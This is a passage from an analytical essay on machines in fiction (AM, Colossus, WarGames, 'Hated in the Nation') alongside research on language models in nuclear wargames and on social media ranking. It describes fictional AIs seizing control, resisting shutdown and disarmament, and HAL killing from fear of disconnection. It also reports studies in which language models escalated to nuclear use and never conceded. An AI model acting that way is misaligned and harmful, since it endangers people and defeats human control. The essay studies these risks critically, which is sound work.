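Writers have used AM more loosely. Recatalyst's *A Cautionary Tale About ChatGPT From 1967* treats AM's emotional outbursts as the dark side of companies' efforts to make AI seem human, such as OpenAI's voice mode for GPT-4o. The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth And I Must Scream* links the story to recent AI systems that have threatened their users. Any resemblance between AM and a threatening chatbot is weak evidence that Ellison foresaw anything, because his story is probably in the chatbot's training text. In Scientific American's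 *Neuroscience in Fiction*, a neuroscientist quotes AM's speech about its hatred and doubts that a conscious machine would turn on people.

Max Daniel's 2017 talk *S-risks*, an introduction to the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, takes its example from the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", though AM might seem an obvious choice. In the episode, people copy human minds into household gadgets and put the copies to work. The owners don't hate the copies, but they don't think the copies' suffering matters.

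Arithmetic helps explain the choice. Five people tortured for 109 years endure 545 years of torture in total. A system that ran a million copied minds in equal pain would cause as much suffering in under five hours, and could do so as a side effect of some ordinary task. Suffering on a huge scale doesn't require hatred, but hatred does change what happens to the victims, because a machine to which people were merely obstacles would have no reason to keep them alive.

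### Whether a mind derived from humans is safer

Suppose that a machine is going to have more power than any person. Its builders might copy a human mind, as Daystrom did, or they might design a new one with whatever motives they choose. (A language model is somewhere in between, since it learns from human writing but doesn't copy anyone's brain.)

In a 1993 essay on the coming of superhuman intelligence, the novelist Vernor Vinge saw a danger in starting from people. He had hoped that machines that amplify the intelligence of individual people would be clearly safer than building an AI, but an informal reviewer pointed out that they would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to see competition as deadly, even where it no longer needs to be. He wrote that a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than "one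 with a kernel based on fang and talon".

This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone being wicked. Daystrom wants to save lives, but he has inherited the habits of ancestors who survived by guarding their rank and fighting back when cornered. Those habits do limited damage in a man giving a lecture, but far more in a machine that controls a starship's weapons. Pinker's view that the desire to dominate comes from natural selection supports Vinge on this point.

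AM shows that the argument leaves out the builders' intentions. Its makers didn't copy anybody's brain, but it was still dangerous because they built it for a war. A newly designed mind is benign only if its builders want it to be, and Vinge's own essay gives a reason to doubt that they would. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Builders under that kind of pressure are likely to put some of the aggression back in.

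The philosopher David Chalmers argued for human-derived minds in *The Singularity* (2010), on the grounds that a system made by copying or extending a human being would probably share that person's basic values. A mind designed from scratch might value almost anything, including things that leave no room for people. A copied mind's values would start out familiar, even if they weren't especially good. People have long experience of what ambitious or frightened human beings do, and of how to bargain with them, shame them or outvote them. Kirk defeats the M-5 with an argument about its guilt that would not have worked on a machine that didn't mind being a murderer.

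Vinge was also drawn to this idea. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, with any injustice "tempered by our knowledge of our roots". He also cited a rule he credited to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Successors who remember being weak might follow this rule, although Vinge admitted that its practical benefit is hard to put into words, since a superhuman mind gains nothing obvious by being kind to people.

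A copied mind's familiarity is less reassuring when it has powers that no person has had. Bargaining and shame work on people partly because people need one another, and a copy that could run a whole fleet by itself might need nobody. It also matters whose mind is copied. Daystrom chose his own, and a man desperate to prove his worth is especially likely to volunteer and especially unfit to be put in charge of weapons.

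A partial copy of a human mind could be worse than either a complete copy or a new design. Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* that research on copying brains might first produce machines that use some of the brain's workings but lack its owner's motives. Ower finds a fictional example in HAL, as Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* describes him. HAL's designers gave him pride, guilt and a fear of extinction, but they only gave him the ability to check his calculations, so he can't recognise that guilt is driving him. They also didn't tell him that disconnection was reversible, and he kills partly because he believes it would end his existence. Telling a machine that disconnection is reversible is easy, but it helps only if that is true and the machine believes it.

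Ted's explanation of AM suggests another danger in copying people. AM suffers because it wants things a buried computer can't have, such as freedom to move and somewhere to belong. A human mind copied into a machine would have the same wants. Someone designing a mind from scratch could leave them out, which is perhaps the best argument for a new design in either story.

Nobody has yet copied a human mind, so the dispute remains theoretical, and the answer depends partly on which outcome a person fears most. A machine with values unrelated to ours might kill everyone because it had another use for the planet, while a copied human probably wouldn't, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects. But a tyrant may also want enemies to suffer, and a machine that only wanted the planet's raw materials would have no reason to keep Ted alive and torture him, as AM does.

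## Colossus (1970) and WarGames (1983): computers in charge of nuclear weapons

The military computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *WarGames* (1983) are dangerous because governments gave them the job of nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an enemy from attacking by threatening to kill much of its population in return. Colossus kills thousands of people, and the *WarGames* computer nearly starts a world war. Unlike AM, which tortures people because it hates them, neither computer hates anyone.

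Under nuclear deterrence, officials plan the killing years ahead and keep missiles aimed at the enemy, hoping never to fire them. As long as people have to carry out the plan, any of them may hesitate or refuse. Officials in both films see this as a weakness and try to remove it by putting a computer in charge.

### How Colossus took over

*Colossus* closely follows a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander in the Second World War, according to ComicBook.com's *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* (2026). Charles Forbin, a scientist, designs Colossus to control America's nuclear weapons from a bomb-proof bunker deep in the Rocky Mountains. The president says it will keep emotion and flawed thinking out of decisions about the missiles. Forbin activates it himself, and the University of Southern California page *Colossus* describes the handover of control as irrevocable.

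The president is pleased to be rid of the responsibility. He adapts Harry Truman's saying that the buck stopped with him, announcing, "Now the buck stops with Colossus." The newspaper columnist Mary O'Keefe, in *Weather Watch*, calls that a real warning sign. Wiener had noticed the same wish to shift dangerous decisions onto a device.

Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, which American intelligence had thought was years away, and reports it. The two governments warily let the machines communicate, and the machines develop a language that no human can read. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments give in. According to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This 50-Year-Old Movie Predicted the Rise of AI*, about four minutes after the first launch, one attack has been aborted and one Soviet town has been destroyed.

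From then on the two computers act as one and rule by threatening to use the missiles. Engineers secretly try to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates missiles in their silos, killing thousands more people. It then tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so.

### A threat with a wider target

Colossus got the idea of nuclear blackmail from its makers, who gave it the missiles, the task of preventing war and the method of threatening anyone who might start one. They assumed it would threaten the Soviet Union, but people in Washington might also start a war, so Colossus threatens them too.

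The order to prevent war also has the fault Wiener found in "The Monkey's Paw", because nobody thought to add that people should stay free. But the computer's control of the missiles matters as much as that omission. A computer that had to prevent war by drafting treaties might have become just as ambitious, but people could have ignored it.

An off switch would have been hard to add because an enemy who could disable Colossus would do so just before attacking. The designers therefore made the machine impossible for anyone to reach, and the defences that keep out Soviet saboteurs also keep out Forbin. Colossus's makers built these defences for it, whereas the M-5 had to put up its own force field.

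Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows that a machine needs no intelligence to do worse. An American general, convinced that communists are poisoning the water supply to weaken his bodily fluids, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviets have built a device that will cover the earth in deadly fallout if anyone attacks them or tries to disarm it. One bomber gets through. The general's aircraft alone could have destroyed some cities, but with the device his paranoia ends the human race. Its makers had made it impossible to call off because an enemy might count on them to change their minds. They had also kept it secret, planning to announce it the following week, so it could not deter anyone. The University of Sydney's short review *Colossus (1970)* (2022) presents Colossus as the answer to this film, a computer that is "not emotional, psychotic, or stupid, unlike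 its human masters". Colossus does correct the fault in Kubrick's device, since it can judge a situation and change course, but it doesn't let anyone else do so.

### Colossus as a warning about AI

Most recent writers take *Colossus* as a warning against putting computers in charge. Hill, in *Every Insufferable AI Guy Should Be Forced To Watch This Classic*, connects the film with advice attributed to IBM training material from 1979, that a computer can never be held accountable and so "must never make a management decision". This argument needs a slight change for nuclear weapons, because punishing the person responsible is little use after a nuclear war. A person in charge is valuable because they have to imagine the consequences beforehand, and because they and their family would suffer them.

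Keith Roysdon's *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, December 2026) singles out a shot, only a few seconds long, of a boy wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo, a stylised eye. He is in a crowd that has gathered to hear what Colossus intends to do with mankind. Roysdon points out that somebody must be making these shirts and that people are buying them, and he compares this with the way some people embrace AI today.

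The shirt is a useful detail because it suggests a way of losing control that an off switch wouldn't prevent. The public might not want anyone to use the switch. Still, one boy's shirt is weak evidence of what the public in the film thinks, and by that point Colossus is ready to kill people who resist.

Roysdon was also writing after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The charge of racing fits *Colossus* better than *Forbidden Planet*, whose Krell had no competitors. Rival governments build Colossus and Guardian separately, and the Americans learn about the Soviet machine only after giving up control of their own.

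*AI* (Joubert, 2026), a letter to a Tucson newspaper, asks why a fiction writer foresaw a problem with AI when programmers and scientists didn't. Joubert had seen the film at a drive-in just after finishing a programming course. But some scientists did foresee the problem. Wiener published his example of the war-game machine six years before Jones's novel, and Good had already imagined an American and a Russian machine joining forces. Jones added the missiles and a government that foolishly gives the machine control of them.

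### The game that WarGames would not end

*WarGames* opens in a missile bunker, where two officers receive an order to launch. One of them cannot bring himself to turn his key. The order was a test, and about a fifth of the crews failed to launch. Officials respond by replacing the crews with a computer, which continually simulates world wars to find the best strategy.

David Lightman, a high-school student looking for unreleased video games, dials into this computer from his bedroom. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. The computer puts his attack on the screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and officers there prepare to fire back at missiles that don't exist. The scientist who designed the program persuades the general in charge to wait. The computer then continues the game by searching for the codes to launch the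 real missiles.

The M-5 mistook an exercise for a real attack. The computer in *WarGames* does not distinguish between the two, because it has only ever played to win a game. Firing real missiles is just its next move, and its builders have removed the officers who knew the difference.

David gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself. Competent players always draw, and the computer learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it can, finds no winner and gives up. It concludes, "The only winning move is not to play," which TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls the film's most memorable line.

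This ending is more hopeful than it should be, because the result depends on how someone defined winning. If the programmers had counted losing 50 million people as a victory when the other side lost 100 million, the same search would have found many winning moves. Wiener had this worry about his war-game machine. The officer in the bunker, by contrast, had not used a simulation when he refused to fire.

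Viewers disagreed about what danger *WarGames* warned of. In a review quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, the critic Roger Ebert thought the film's message was that sooner or later a "sublimely confident" thinking machine would blow everyone up. TWZ describes it as essentially a film about hacking and the weakness of computer networks, and the American government also took it that way.

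### Reagan's question

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, he put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the meeting.

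Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Kaplan (2016) interprets this as asking whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. Vessey told the president a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan says Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later in a classified directive, NSDD-145.

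Reagan signed the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September. It described government computers and communications as highly vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. Agencies had to secure any system that handled classified information and protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the risk. A steering group that included several cabinet members would oversee the work, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, as national manager.

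The directive therefore deals with hacking like David's. The published text, which omits at least one passage, doesn't address what the computer did after he broke in. Reagan's officials set no rule about whether a computer may judge that an attack is under way, or about how much officers should trust what it shows them.

This was a serious omission, because the same confusion can start without an intruder. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system, and officers had to work out whether the Soviet attack on their screens was real, a problem that better passwords would not have solved.

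The focus on break-ins has ordinary explanations. The NSA already existed to keep intruders out of communications, while probably no agency was responsible for checking whether a machine's judgement was sound. Officials could also say that no American computer had authority to launch missiles by itself, so that part of the film was fiction, but they could act on a warning about break-ins right away.

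### How much the film caused

The surviving paperwork doesn't mention the film, though Kaplan's sequence of events is striking. A CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983 accompanies an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). It records that Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft.

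The timing fits Kaplan's account, and so does a note on the routing sheet that the draft now included computers and that this significantly changed its scope. If the film influenced the directive, the addition of computers is the change one would expect.

But the NSA had its own reasons to want computers included. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page from a privacy group, quotes a memorandum by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director. Brooks wrote that the NSA had "engineered" NSDD-145 through the Reagan administration, gaining responsibility for the security of all American information systems. Congress was also working on the subject. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, testimony by Congress's auditors, cites a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on computer security and privacy, which came out five months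 before Reagan signed the directive.

The NSA and others probably already wanted a broader directive, and it was probably easier to get one because Reagan couldn't stop thinking about *WarGames*. A similar directive would likely have come without the film, perhaps later or with less power for the NSA. The case for the film's influence would be much stronger if a memo gave Reagan's question as the reason for de Graffenreid's group.

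Vessey's quick answer also counts against calling *WarGames* an early warning about hacking. If he could find out within a week that the problem was worse than Reagan thought, somebody in the government must have known already. The film was still useful, because it brought an existing warning to the one person who could order every agency to act on it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Both films suggest that a computer in charge of nuclear weapons will lack people's reluctance to use them. Researchers can test a version of this idea by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found that several models of the time tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

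Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a longer, more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

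At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting its forces on alert. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland with the largest weapons. The models differed in how far they escalated.

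| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Under Payne's rules, a nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going further than the player had chosen. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. In one, it had held back for most of the game and was losing, with a deadline at turn 20. On turn 19 it ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into total war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a crisis about fear of a first strike.

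Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and the models chose none of them in 329 turns, even when they were losing badly. Threats didn't work very well. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time. Colossus gets its way because frightened governments give in, but its threats might have failed against opponents like these models.

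GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline and never won, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75%. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

### Why the models used the weapons

Payne considers several explanations. One is that the models feel no fear, whereas intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, the president in *Colossus* was wrong to think that missiles are safer away from emotion. Another is that the models learned from Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Radius gives a similar explanation for the robots' violence in *R.U.R.*, but he attributes it to human writing more broadly. Payne also suggests that people's refusal to use these weapons since 1945 may be weaker than it looks,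 since no crisis has tested it severely enough.

The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A side wins by gaining territory, and the side that acts more aggressively in a turn gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was. A nuclear exchange damages both sides' forces, but a player can still win afterwards. All of Payne's games had a winner, whereas the computer in *WarGames* stopped because it couldn't find a winner. GPT-5.2's record shows how these rules put cautious players at a disadvantage. It held back in the games without deadlines and lost all of those it played against other models. A fairer test of the films' premise would also include games in which both sides lose if either uses nuclear weapons.

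The scenarios also encouraged bold action. One leader's profile described him as highly tolerant of risk and fond of dramatic gestures, and some scenarios presented a player's opportunity as one that might not come again. A model that acted boldly may partly have been following its instructions.

Payne's experiment also had no human players. He compares the models with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but people might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game where nobody really dies. Payne does cite one study that compared models with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave an American–Chinese crisis to language models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. This makes it less likely that Payne's results come only from the rules of his game, though the two studies used different games and models.

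Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects from those of other details of the story. A language model may recognize that it is in a game and behave more recklessly than it would in a war, the reverse of the problem in *WarGames*, where the computer treated a war as a game. Researchers can't safely test this by giving a model control of real missiles.

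The results are still enough to reject the idea that a machine without emotions would automatically be more careful with nuclear weapons, but they can't show how likely a current model would be to use one in a real crisis.

### Promises of human control

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn.

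This is one sentence in an account of a meeting. It doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check on the other. It plainly rules out Colossus, but it is less clear whether it rules out the device in *Dr. Strangelove*, whose builders could claim that they had made the decision themselves, in advance, by switching it on.

It would not have prevented the first half of the crisis in *WarGames* either. The general at NORAD is human and in control, but he nearly orders a launch because a computer has shown him an attack that isn't happening. Britain, France and the United States went further in 2022, when they promised to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. That wording matters more for language models, because Payne expects armed forces to use AI to judge how a crisis is developing long before anyone lets it fire a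 missile. An officer with ten minutes to decide may have little information besides the machine's assessment.

A government also has a reason to break such a promise. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which found that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether it is carried out. The builders of the device in *Dr. Strangelove* reasoned the same way.

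## Hated in the Nation (2016): machines that carry out a crowd's anger

In "Hated in the Nation", a *Black Mirror* episode that Netflix released in October 2016, anyone with a phone can help choose whom machines kill, a decision that governments make in *Colossus* and *WarGames*. Many participants think they are joking, and none of them could kill anybody alone.

### The game of consequences

The episode is set in near-future Britain, where bees have died out and a company called Granular has built millions of robot bees to pollinate plants. The government helped pay for them on the secret condition that they carry facial recognition, so that the security services could use them to watch people.

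Two detectives, Karin Parke and Blue Coulson, investigate the death of Jo Powers, a journalist whom crowds had been abusing online. A robot bee had burrowed into the part of her brain that registers pain, and she cut her own throat to end the pain. The next day, a rapper who had insulted a young fan also dies with a bee in his brain.

Coulson then finds a video that automated accounts have been spreading. It gives the rules of a "game of consequences". Players post the name and photo of someone they dislike with the hashtag #DeathTo. Whoever has the most mentions dies after 5 p.m., and the count resets at midnight. Fresh Air's radio interview *'Black Mirror' Creator Dramatizes Our Worst Nightmares About Technology* (2016) plays the dialogue explaining these rules at the start.

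The third victim is Clara Meades, who had posed disrespectfully with a war memorial in a photograph. Police take her to a safe house, but a bee gets in through an extractor fan. By now the public knows the deaths are real, but people keep posting, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer moves to the top of the count.

Garrett Scholes, a former Granular employee whose flatmate tried to kill herself after a wave of online abuse, is behind the game. He uses the daily killings to draw people into using the hashtag, and has collected the phone identification numbers of everyone who did. When an official insists on deactivating the bees, over Parke's objections, the bees stop for a moment and then kill all 387,036 of those people.

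### How the count turns dislike into a killing

A primary school teacher who posted Powers's name thought the hashtag was a harmless game. If Powers led the count by thousands, the teacher's post made no difference to the result, and neither did any other single post naming Powers. But together those posts put her at the top of the count.

Unlike in *Forbidden Planet*, where one person's murderous impulse is enough to kill, people die in "Hated in the Nation" because the system adds together many posts that each have almost no power.

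Scholes's way of counting makes this worse. It sets no minimum number of votes, so somebody dies every day, however little hatred there is. If 10,000 people posted and spread their choices widely enough, a few dozen mentions could be fatal. Nobody can vote against a killing either, so a million people who loved Clara Meades could not have lowered her total. Goodwill does not add up here as Yudkowsky hoped it would.

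A post also counts regardless of what its author meant. SlashFilm's *Black Mirror's Hated In The Nation Was True-To-Life For Creator Charlie Booker* points out that some people used the hashtag to make a joke or to ask what it was. The detective Nick Shelton posts Scholes's own name to provoke him, and dies with the others who used the hashtag.

The crowd is not responsible for most of the deaths, though. The daily vote kills three people, but nobody votes for the massacre at the end, which Scholes carries out alone because of a grudge. He also chose to make the vote lethal. In the standard terms this is misuse, and the ending is closer to Morbius and his monster than to a crowd's anger. The episode's new idea is in the first three killings, where a machine kills the person the crowd chose.

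### The writer's intention and other people's warnings

Charlie Brooker, who created *Black Mirror* and wrote this episode, received many threats in 2004 after he ended a newspaper column with a joke about assassinating George W. Bush. He told Fresh Air that such a crowd moves on to somebody else the next day, so the incident is "ephemeral to them" even if its effect on the target is immense. The game in the episode follows the same daily pattern, resetting at midnight so that the crowd can choose a new target.

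Charlie Brooker denied that he was trying to predict anything. In the BBC's *Black Mirror: Backlash against writer inspired episode*, he said that he starts from a "what if" idea, hoped he was not a prophet, and was "incredibly optimistic about technology". He expected people to work out a code of conduct for the internet without new laws. When Shepherd suggested in *Charlie Brooker interview* (2019) that a later episode might be a warning, Brooker replied, "Our stories are not warnings."

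Viewers can still take a warning from a story whose author didn't intend one. In *Black Mirror's "Hated in the Nation"*, a student review for the University of Melbourne, Kwon finds a warning about social media companies that let outrage spread because it keeps people on their sites. Kwon also finds one about "function creep", in which a technology acquires uses beyond its original purpose, as when a machine built to pollinate flowers is used to recognise faces.

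USC Libraries' *AI & Society* uses the episode to teach AI alignment. It argues that no machine goes rogue, and that a system perfectly aligned with its coded objectives can still be dangerous once somebody exploits it. This is right about the danger, but it stretches the word "aligned", since Scholes gave the bees new objectives and their makers' problem was therefore one of security.

SlashFilm calls "the algorithm" and the lack of regulation the real villain. The episode only modestly supports this view, because automated accounts spread the video and the calculation that picks the target is a simple tally.

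Kwon's point about function creep is the most useful of these to an engineer because it suggests leaving out facial recognition. The bees could have pollinated just as well without it, and Scholes would have found it much harder to aim them at one person. The warning about online hatred came rather late, since Brooker had noticed social media becoming more toxic by about 2013. The surveillance wasn't new either. Smith (2019), in *On Killer Bees and GCHQ*, connects the episode with the secret government programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

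### What a social media feed adds up

A social media feed also collects small reactions from many people and uses them to decide what appears at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter, now X, did this in April 2023. For each tweet, Twitter predicted whether the user would engage in any of ten ways, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Tweets likely to get more engagement appeared higher in the feed.

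Such a system treats engagement as a sign that people want to see something, so it tends to act on their impulses rather than their reflection, as the Krell machine did. It can also be wrong about what people want, as Scholes's count is, because a reply condemning a cruel post still counts as engagement.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a feed ranks posts only by how likely readers are to reply. One reader in a hundred replies to a post about the council's budget, and three in a hundred reply to a post that calls the councillors traitors. The feed puts the second post at the top, although 97 out of 100 readers didn't reply to it.

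It is hard to tell from what people see whether real feeds favour hostility in this way, because someone who chooses to follow angry people will have an angry feed under any system. Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for each user. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person first, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They then showed each person all the tweets in random order and asked about each one, including how angry its author was and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

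The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much tweets in the chronological feed ordinarily vary.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

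Political tweets in the engagement ranking expressed much more anger from their authors than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average one would be angrier than about 77% of the chronological feed's political tweets. The ranking also showed more tweets that attacked the other political side (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17 standard deviations).

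The last row of the table shows the gap between what people do and what they say they want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Asked directly, though, they liked its choice of tweets only slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen anyway. (Milli and colleagues didn't record clicks, so the two halves of this comparison come from different groups of users.)

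### What people ask to see

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

But nearly all of that reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets by people on the other side became rarer. When people stopped to think about what they wanted, many still wanted to see their opponents insulted. This is a much milder form of the difficulty that Yudkowsky accepted about people who would still hate others after reflection.

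The researchers got better results with another version of the feed, which broke ties between tweets a person liked equally in favour of those that didn't attack the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. The designers of a feed may therefore have to decide for themselves that hostility is bad, because neither clicks nor surveys reliably show this.

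But twenty tweets is a very small pool, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. People might welcome polite posts from their opponents if a platform searched all its posts to find them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt just after reading each tweet, which doesn't show whether a feed changes how they feel about their opponents in general. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this by changing live feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

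During the presidential campaign in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw, or roughly 17 posts a day.

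After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week and added extra ones to other people's. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while adding posts raised it by only 23%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, was wary of censorship and told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything." People could still find the posts if they scrolled far enough.

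The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings toward the other party take about three years to cool by that much. The results are fairly uncertain, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about four degrees.

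In surveys inside the feed, people were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. This difference had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feeling toward the other party therefore outlasted the anger by at least a day, but nobody measured it after that.

Taking the hostile posts out of view had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they reposted or liked things. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company could do the same without losing much business. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the hostile ones got no more than the moderate ones, which complicates the idea that hostility spreads because it gets more clicks. X's ranking may therefore promote hostility partly as a side effect of promoting politics, although this doesn't explain why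 Milli and colleagues found that it selected angrier tweets even among political ones.

### Experiments that found little change

In the largest experiments on this question, however, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranking on some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one during the 2020 American election. These people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that they found no detectable effect on political attitudes or hostility toward the other party.

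Switching off a ranking system might not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with 4,965 American users of X over about seven weeks in 2023. Some had been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, and the researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds.

People newly switched to the ranked feed moved toward more conservative positions and were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no measurable effect on people's political views, as in the Meta study. The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So the Meta result doesn't prove that ranking has no political effect.

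The Meta result on hostility can't be explained away in the same manner, because Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off had a significant effect on hostility between the parties. Opinions about policies and events did change.

These results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues if the effect depends on how many hostile posts are removed. Switching to a chronological feed changes the whole feed but removes only some of the hostile posts, whereas the browser extension hid nearly all of them and left the other posts alone. Election season may have mattered too, though the Meta experiments also took place during an election.

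All of these experiments also share a limitation that Milli and colleagues describe. They change what one user sees while everyone else goes on writing for the old system. If people have learned over the years that insults get attention, the chronological feed is full of insults too, and comparing the feeds will understate the ranking's effect. This may not have happened, but an experiment on individual users can't show whether it has.

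### How far this is from the robot bees

There is good evidence that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people angrier and more hostile posts than they would otherwise have seen, and that such posts make people angrier while they read them. There is some evidence that seeing more or fewer hostile posts for a week slightly changes how people feel about the other party. None of these studies has shown that the ranking makes people more hostile in the long term.

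Feeling two degrees colder toward a party is also much milder than wishing someone dead, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone went on to threaten or attack another person. They studied hostility between political parties, while the crowd in the episode targets individuals. In the episode, a swarm of robots controlled by one man does the killing, and a feed has no equivalent to that.

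The comparison works better for the abuse that precedes the killings. Even there, a crowd doesn't need a ranking system, as Brooker learned in 2004 when strangers threatened him by email. To measure how much ranking adds, researchers would need to know how many of the people who join in abusing a stranger saw the original post only because an algorithm showed it to them. They could hardly stage such an attack on a real person, but a platform that records what it showed each user could work this out for past attacks.

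## What the stories agree and disagree on about control and design

The table compares the seven machines.

| Machine | Source of the destructive drive | How it reaches the machine | Missing check | Can anyone stop it? | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
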